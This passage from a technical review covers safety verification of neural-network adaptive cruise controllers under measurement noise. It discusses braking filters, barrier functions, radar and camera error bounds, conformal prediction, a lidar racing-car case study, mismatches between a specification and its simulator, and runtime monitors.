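For the two-state model, the braking condition provides a simple filter. In each period, it considers every true state that could lie behind the readings and asks whether full braking would still be enough after one more period of the network's command. If so, it passes the command on. Otherwise it chooses the mildest braking that meets the test, or full braking if nothing does. With a braking limit of 6 m/s², a control period of 0.1 seconds and an approach speed reading of 10 m/s, it demands the following:

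| Gap reading | Exact readings | Errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 11 m | Any command | Braking of at least 1.3 m/s² |
| 10.5 m | Any command | Braking of at least 4.2 m/s² |
| 10.2 m | Any command within 4.9 m/s² of acceleration | Full braking |
| 9 m | Braking of at least 2.0 m/s² | Full braking, and a collision may already be unavoidable |

This filter works for any network and any known noise radius, provided that the true state satisfies the braking condition at the start and the lead vehicle keeps its speed. If the filter passes or adjusts a command, every possible state still satisfies the condition one period later. If it brakes fully, the true state still satisfies the condition, because full braking always preserves it. The last entry in the table means only that the readings can't rule out a state that already violates the condition.

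The filter's drawback is unnecessary braking. With errors of up to 10 m in the measured gap and 5 m/s in the measured approach speed, the linear controller could crash after about 9 seconds without the filter. The filter would prevent that crash, but at a measured approach speed of 10 m/s it would brake fully whenever the measured gap is less than 28.75 m, even if the true gap is almost 39 m. If the lead vehicle can also brake, the filter has to keep a longer gap even when both cars drive at the same speed.

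A robust action governor applies the same idea to systems without a braking formula. Before the drive, a program computes a set of safe states. From each state in the set, at least one command keeps the next state in the set under every permitted disturbance. During the drive, the governor chooses whichever of these commands is closest to the network's.

The standard governor receives the exact state, and only the motion is uncertain. Treating the readings as the state and the noise as a disturbance doesn't work well, because the velocity error can swing from +0.5 to −0.5 m/s between periods, which changes the reading by 1 m/s. The governor would have to allow for this change in the same direction every period, equivalent to an acceleration of 10 m/s². Brakes of 6 m/s² can't counter that, so no safe set would exist. By contrast, the simple filter needs less than 2 m of extra gap for the same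 noise at an approach speed of 10 m/s. A governor for noisy readings should therefore use bounds on the true state, such as those from an interval observer.

### Barrier functions with a margin for noise

A filter based on a control barrier function h needs to enforce only one inequality. The function h is positive in the states the car should stay in and zero at their edge, which is the opposite sign convention to the barrier certificate. The filter allows only commands under which h falls no faster than αh, where α is a chosen constant. The closer the car gets to the edge, the more slowly h is allowed to fall, so h never becomes negative.

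With a braking limit of 6 m/s², the braking condition suggests h = 12p − v². The command a then has to satisfy

12v − 2va + α(12p − v²) ≥ 0.

For a gap of 20 m, an approach speed of 10 m/s and α = 0.5 per second, this requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s².

A measurement-robust control barrier function evaluates the left-hand side at the readings and requires it to exceed a margin instead of zero. The margin is an upper bound on how much the left-hand side could differ between the readings and the true state, and part of it grows with the size of the command. For errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s, the margin in this example is 17.25 + |a|, which raises the required braking to 3.5 m/s². Checking every possible true state would give 3.2 m/s², but the margin is easier to compute because it needs only bounds on how quickly each term changes with the state.

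If a permitted command meets this stricter inequality at every moment, the true state stays safe for all errors within the noise radius. A controller that holds its command for 0.1 seconds needs a further margin for the motion during that time. The car also brakes earlier and harder than it would with exact readings.

Sometimes no command meets the inequality. Suppose the readings show an approach speed of 0.4 m/s, with an error of up to 0.5 m/s. The cars may not be approaching each other, and stronger braking then increases the margin by more than it increases the left-hand side. At this speed reading, every command fails the inequality when the gap reading is below 2.9 m. Yet at a gap reading of 2 m, full braking would be safe in every possible true state, so the filter needs full braking as a separate fallback.

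### When no command is safe

Full braking is a good fallback only if nothing is close behind. Suppose a following car is so near that the ego vehicle can brake at no more than 5 m/s² without causing a rear-end collision. The measured gap to the lead vehicle is 10 m and the measured approach speed is 10 m/s, with errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s. If the true values are 11 m and 9.5 m/s, steady braking at 4.1 m/s² is enough. If they are 9 m and 10.5 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 6.1 m/s², which is over the limit.

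No command is safe in both cases, although exact readings would reveal a safe one in the first. Repair, retraining and filtering can't solve this once it happens. The ego vehicle has to avoid such situations by slowing down earlier, or it needs a more accurate sensor.

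## Where does the noise bound come from, and does it hold on a real road?

To rely on a proof, engineers need evidence that the errors of the car's own sensors stay within its noise radius.

### Radar and camera errors

Radar measures the gap and the relative velocity directly, and manufacturers publish error figures for both. The table compares the radii in three verification studies with the figures in three data sheets: AUMOVIO's *ARS 408-21 long range radar sensor 77 GHz* (2025), Bosch's *Front radar premium*, and Bosch's *Long-Range Radar Sensor LRR3*, which covers an older model.

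| Sensor or study | Distance | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| ARS 408-21 | 0.10 m near, 0.40 m far | 0.03 m/s |
| Front radar premium | 0.11 to 0.22 m | 0.04 m/s |
| LRR3 | 0.1 m | 0.12 m/s |
| Bacci and colleagues, cruise control | 0.05 m | 0.05 m/s |
| Lan and colleagues, cruise control | 0.001 m | 0.001 m/s |
| *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, single car | 0.5 to 1 m | 0.25 to 0.5 m/s |

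Both cruise control studies assume distance errors smaller than those of any of the radars. The radii in the last row are large enough, but they describe uncertainty about the state of a single car that must stay on a five-metre-wide road, not errors in measuring the distance to another car. Bacci and colleagues' velocity radius applies to the ego vehicle's speed, which a car doesn't normally measure by radar.

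The error bounds in the earlier examples, 1 m and 0.5 m/s, would cover all three radars. For the linear controller a = 0.2(30 − p) − v, constant errors at the data sheet limits shorten the gap by 0.54 m with the ARS 408-21, 0.42 m with the newer Bosch radar and 0.70 m with the LRR3. The LRR3 shortens it most, despite its small distance error, because it has the largest velocity error.

The data sheet figures can't be treated as hard limits on radar noise. If they could, the noise would be a minor problem for this controller. AUMOVIO's accuracy figures apply to point targets, but a real vehicle is several metres long and reflects from several places. Bosch's newer sheet lists "precision", which usually means the scatter of repeated readings and doesn't include a constant offset. None of the data sheets gives the share of readings that stay within its figures.

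That share matters because a normal distribution, the usual model of sensor noise, puts no limit on the size of an error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with one reading every 72 milliseconds, the ARS 408-21's approximate cycle time. An error of more than three standard deviations then occurs about every 27 seconds, one of more than four about every 19 minutes, and one of more than five about every 35 hours.

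A further problem is that the radar's error in road measurements grew with the distance to the other vehicle and with the relative velocity. *Data-Driven Object Vehicle Estimation by Radar Accuracy Modeling with Weighted Interpolation* found this by comparing 193,324 radar samples with positions from differential GPS, a more accurate form of satellite positioning. The study attributes the growth with velocity to the radar's delay.

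Camera errors grow much faster with distance. On a flat road, a camera system can calculate the gap from how far below the horizon the lead vehicle's wheels appear. With a camera 1.2 m above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels (invented but plausible values), the wheels appear 60 pixels below the horizon at 20 m and 12 pixels below it at 100 m. A one-pixel error changes the estimated gap by about 0.3 m at 20 m and by 8 to 9 m at 100 m. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua derive bounds on the accuracy of distance and relative velocity from this kind of geometry.

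Relative velocity is even harder to measure, because a camera system has to estimate it from how quickly the lead vehicle's image grows. At 100 m, a car 1.8 m wide spans 18 pixels. If the system compares two images taken 0.1 seconds apart, an error of a tenth of a pixel in the change in width makes the velocity wrong by 5.6 m/s. Comparing images one second apart reduces the error to 0.56 m/s, but the result is an average over the past second and therefore about half a second out of date.

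### From pixels to a safety claim

When a neural network estimates the gap from an image, a verifier can bound part of the error. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, proceed in three steps:

1. They assume that each pixel may differ from its undisturbed value by at most δ.
2. They bound the network's output over all images within this limit. The largest deviation from the true state is η.
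3. They use η as the noise radius of the controller's reading and compute the reachable set.

They demonstrated the method on two unrelated problems, neither of them cruise control. For step 2, they used a network that outputs about 0 for an even handwritten digit and 1 for an odd one. When each pixel could change by 0.01, the bounds on the output error averaged about 0.1 in either direction and reached 0.29 for the worst of 100 images. For step 3, they used an electric motor whose speed and current had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They could prove safety for a reading error of 0.05 but not for 0.1.

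The method assumes that the network's estimate is exactly right when the image is undisturbed. No trained network is that accurate, so a safety claim also has to account for the network's error on undisturbed images.

The cruise control case in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* includes both errors. A small simulated car follows another. A five-layer network estimates the distance between them from 24 × 48 pixel images, and a linear controller uses that estimate and the following car's exact velocity. The distance must stay between 0.5 and 1.9 (the paper gives no units) while the lead car's speed varies between 0.2 and 0.6.

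The paper bounds how far the estimates for any two permitted images can differ if no pixel differs by more than δ. A bound for one image would not be enough, because nobody knows in advance which images the camera will take. The method analyses two copies of the network together, with an extra variable at each neuron for the difference between the copies. If the input of a ReLU neuron changes by Δ, its output changes by some amount between 0 and Δ, whatever the input was. In a small example where the true maximum change in output is 0.2, this gave a bound of 0.3, compared with 1.5 when the copies were linked only at their inputs and outputs. The method handled networks with more than 5,000 neurons in under five hours, while exact methods couldn't finish one with 64 neurons in a day.

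Changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range can shift the cruise control network's distance estimate by at most 0.0568. The largest error on undisturbed images in the dataset was 0.0730. These add up to 0.1298, and a separate invariant calculation showed that the car stays safe for errors of up to 0.14.

Only the first of these two errors has a proven bound. The second is the largest error found on the images in the dataset, and it makes up more than half of the total. If an undisturbed image outside the dataset produced an error 14% larger than that, the total could exceed 0.14, and then the proof would no longer apply. Rain or low sun can also change an image by far more than 2/255.

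The published equation of motion also mistakenly omits a factor of 0.1. Without it, the other car's speed could change the distance by 0.2 in every step, and no permitted speed of the ego vehicle could compensate. With the factor restored, a rough calculation gives a limit close to the published 0.14, so the mistake is probably only in the printed equation.

Simulated attacks were consistent with the result. In over 1,000 minutes of simulation with pixel changes of up to 2/255, the distance error never exceeded 0.14. At 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

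### Bounds estimated from recorded errors

If engineers cannot prove a bound on the estimation error, they can derive one from recorded errors. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. For example, if an engineer collects 999 distance errors and sorts them from smallest to largest, the next error has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th, provided it arises under the same conditions as the recorded ones.

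This guarantee is much weaker than a noise radius that always holds. If each of the 50 readings in a 5-second drive has a 1% chance of an error above the bound, the chance of at least one such error can be as high as 50%. The engineer could instead record the largest error in each of 999 drives, so that the 99% guarantee applies to a whole drive. Someone who makes 500 such drives a year should still expect up to five with an error above the bound. If the engineer recorded the drives in summer, the guarantee doesn't apply to driving in snow.

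A single bound for all distances can also be too conservative. The camera's error at 100 m is more than 8 m. If that were the bound everywhere, a car approaching at 10 m/s with a braking limit of 6 m/s² would need a gap of about 17 m instead of about 9 m. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead derives bounds that vary with the state and uses them in reachability analysis. In a test with a car that has to climb out of a valley, these bounds produced significantly smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time. A follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), uses a genetic algorithm to choose how to divide up the states. More regions can make the bounds tighter, but each region needs enough recorded errors of its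 own.

Another approach has the perception system estimate its own uncertainty. *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties* (2024) applies a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, to cruise control. Each network takes a pair of camera images and outputs a distance and a variance. An ensemble's combined variance is usually the average of these variances plus the variance of the distance estimates. If three networks estimate 38, 40 and 42 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, the combined standard deviation is about 1.9 m. A model predictive controller then plans the acceleration so that the car keeps a safe distance with a chosen probability.

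The networks may all make the same mistake and then agree, so the variance stays small. The study also assumes the errors average to zero, which excludes a constant offset, the most harmful kind of error for the linear controller. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) adds conformal prediction to an ensemble, so the bound no longer has to rely on the networks' own uncertainty estimates. Its controller plans with a margin for perception errors around the predicted motion.

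Perception error models include missing readings as well as inaccurate ones. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model whether the system detects the lead vehicle with a Markov chain, a random process that switches between a few modes, and add normally distributed noise to the measurements. For a linear controller, they derive a condition under which the average squared deviation from the desired state stays bounded, and they apply this condition to cruise control.

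A bound on the average squared deviation of the gap does not rule out a collision. If that average is 4 m² and a collision requires a deviation of 30 m, the chance of a collision at any given moment is at most 4/900, or 0.44%, but the chance over a whole drive can be higher.

### Errors that no small radius covers

A missed detection can make the road look empty. If the lead vehicle is 40 m away and the reading jumps to the radar's maximum range of 250 m, the error is 210 m. The linear controller would command an acceleration of 44 m/s², so the car would accelerate as hard as it could. A noise radius large enough to include this error would allow almost any gap to be measured as almost any other, and no useful controller could pass verification.

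If the controller knows that a reading is missing, one can bound the length of the dropout instead of the size of the error. At an approach speed of 10 m/s, a car that doesn't brake during a one-second dropout needs 10 m of extra gap. The logical proof by Prebet and colleagues already allows any reaction time up to a limit T, so T could include the longest permitted dropout. Bounding the dropout doesn't help when the system misses a vehicle and treats the road as open.

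False detections mostly cause unnecessary braking, which is dangerous if another car follows closely. A radar can also merge two vehicles into one. The ARS 408-21 can separate objects at long range if they are at least 1.6° apart, which is 4.2 m at 150 m. That is wider than a typical lane, so the radar may not distinguish two cars driving side by side at the same speed.

Delay causes smaller errors, but it is always present. If a reading is 0.1 seconds old and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the measured gap is 1 m too long, which equals the full noise radius in the earlier examples. If the lead vehicle is braking at 8 m/s², the same delay makes the measured relative velocity 0.8 m/s too high, which exceeds the 0.5 m/s radius. Both errors make the situation look safer than it is, and they last as long as the approach and the braking continue. A proof can account for delay by adding past states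 to the model or by using a radius that grows with the closing speed and the possible acceleration.

### Verified racing cars with faulty lidar

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tested verified neural controllers on a real vehicle, a small racing car in a hallway. Unlike cruise controllers, the networks only steered the car, which ran at constant throttle with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. Each of the 12 networks tested on the car received 21 laser distance measurements from a lidar. The mathematical model calculated these distances from the positions of the car and the walls, without noise.

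A verifier proved for 7 of the 12 networks that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds. Each network then drove the real car ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unmodified. These are the runs in which the car didn't hit a wall:

| Networks | Most reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
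| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The verified networks did only slightly better than the others. When a laser beam bounces off a reflective surface, the lidar reports no obstacle in that direction, an error the model didn't include. These errors caused crashes even with most of the reflective surfaces covered. The lidar was also unreliable beyond 5 m, so the researchers limited its range to that distance.

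The difficulty of verifying a network predicted its behaviour better than the success of the proof did. For two of the seven networks with a proof, the verifier had to divide the starting positions into finer pieces. These two completed 0 and 2 of their ten runs in the unmodified hallway, while the other five each completed nine. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs finer pieces may be less robust to changes in its inputs. However, the two networks were also trained with a different algorithm from the other five, so the algorithm may explain the difference.

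Removing five random lidar beams near the turn caused similar crashes in simulation. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a network that could handle such faults, but they didn't succeed.

### A specification and a simulator that disagreed

A wrong model can invalidate a proof even if every reading is exact. Prebet and colleagues studied a highway driving problem from the 2025 ABZ conference, which came with a written specification and a simulator called highway-env. They proved a set of safe commands from the specification, trained networks in the simulator, and checked whether the networks stayed within the set. The two descriptions differed in several ways:

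- **Commands.** In the specification, the brake command always slows a moving car. In the simulator's original settings, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s when told to brake.
- **The car ahead.** The specification allows it to brake hard at any time. The simulator uses a model from traffic jam research in which cars rarely do so.
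- **Braking power.** The specification allows the ego vehicle's brakes to be weaker than their maximum, but the simulator always gives them full power.
- **Time steps.** The specification describes continuous motion, while the simulator advances in steps.

After correcting the commands, Prebet and colleagues trained a network that had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary simulations. The same network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulations in which the car ahead made an emergency stop and the ego vehicle had only its weakest guaranteed braking. The verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network gave an unsafe command.

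They then trained a smaller network with frequent emergency braking by other cars. It had no crashes in 1,000 random simulations with a braking car ahead, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead and 4,852 with ordinary traffic.

Some of these crashes occurred even when the ego vehicle braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. These full-braking crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared when the steps were finer, but in almost all of these cases the network's own commands still caused a crash.

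### Detecting a broken assumption while driving

One response to these failures is to have the car check its assumptions as it drives. Large, sudden errors are easy to detect. With errors of up to 1 m in the gap reading and 0.5 m/s in the relative speed reading, a period of 0.1 seconds and relative accelerations of up to 10 m/s², the change between two successive gap readings can differ from the predicted change by at most 2.1 m. A jump from 40 to 250 m therefore reveals a fault immediately. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (2021) and Lan and colleagues use interval observers to apply more systematic versions of this check to neural cruise controllers.

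Such a check can miss slow errors. Suppose the gap reading drifts from the true gap by 0.4 m every second while the velocity reading stays exact. The readings look the same as if the gap reading were exact and the velocity reading were wrong by 0.4 m/s, which the noise radius permits. After 20 seconds, the gap reading is wrong by 8 m and the monitor still raises no alarm.

A second sensor would help detect large errors. At a gap of 30 m, a one-pixel error in the camera from the earlier example shifts its distance estimate by about 0.8 m, so the camera would reveal a radar error of 8 m. At 100 m, the camera's own error may be just as large as the radar's, so it would not. Both sensors can also fail together, for example in heavy rain.

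Detection must leave the car enough time to respond. If detection takes 0.3 seconds at an approach speed of 10 m/s, the car needs at least 3 m of extra gap, and more if it accelerated in the meantime. Prebet and colleagues tested two monitors that replace unsafe commands, and neither had a crash in 1,000 simulations with a braking car ahead. This shows that the monitors can correct a badly trained network, but they received exact readings, so their ability to cope with a faulty sensor wasn't tested.

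One of the monitors normally checks whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and stops enforcing safe commands when they don't. The simulator differed from the model so often that this check would have switched off the protection in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state was inside the proven safe set. They also had to relax the set's speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. A strict check would probably fail often on a real road too, and relaxing it may cause it to miss important violations.
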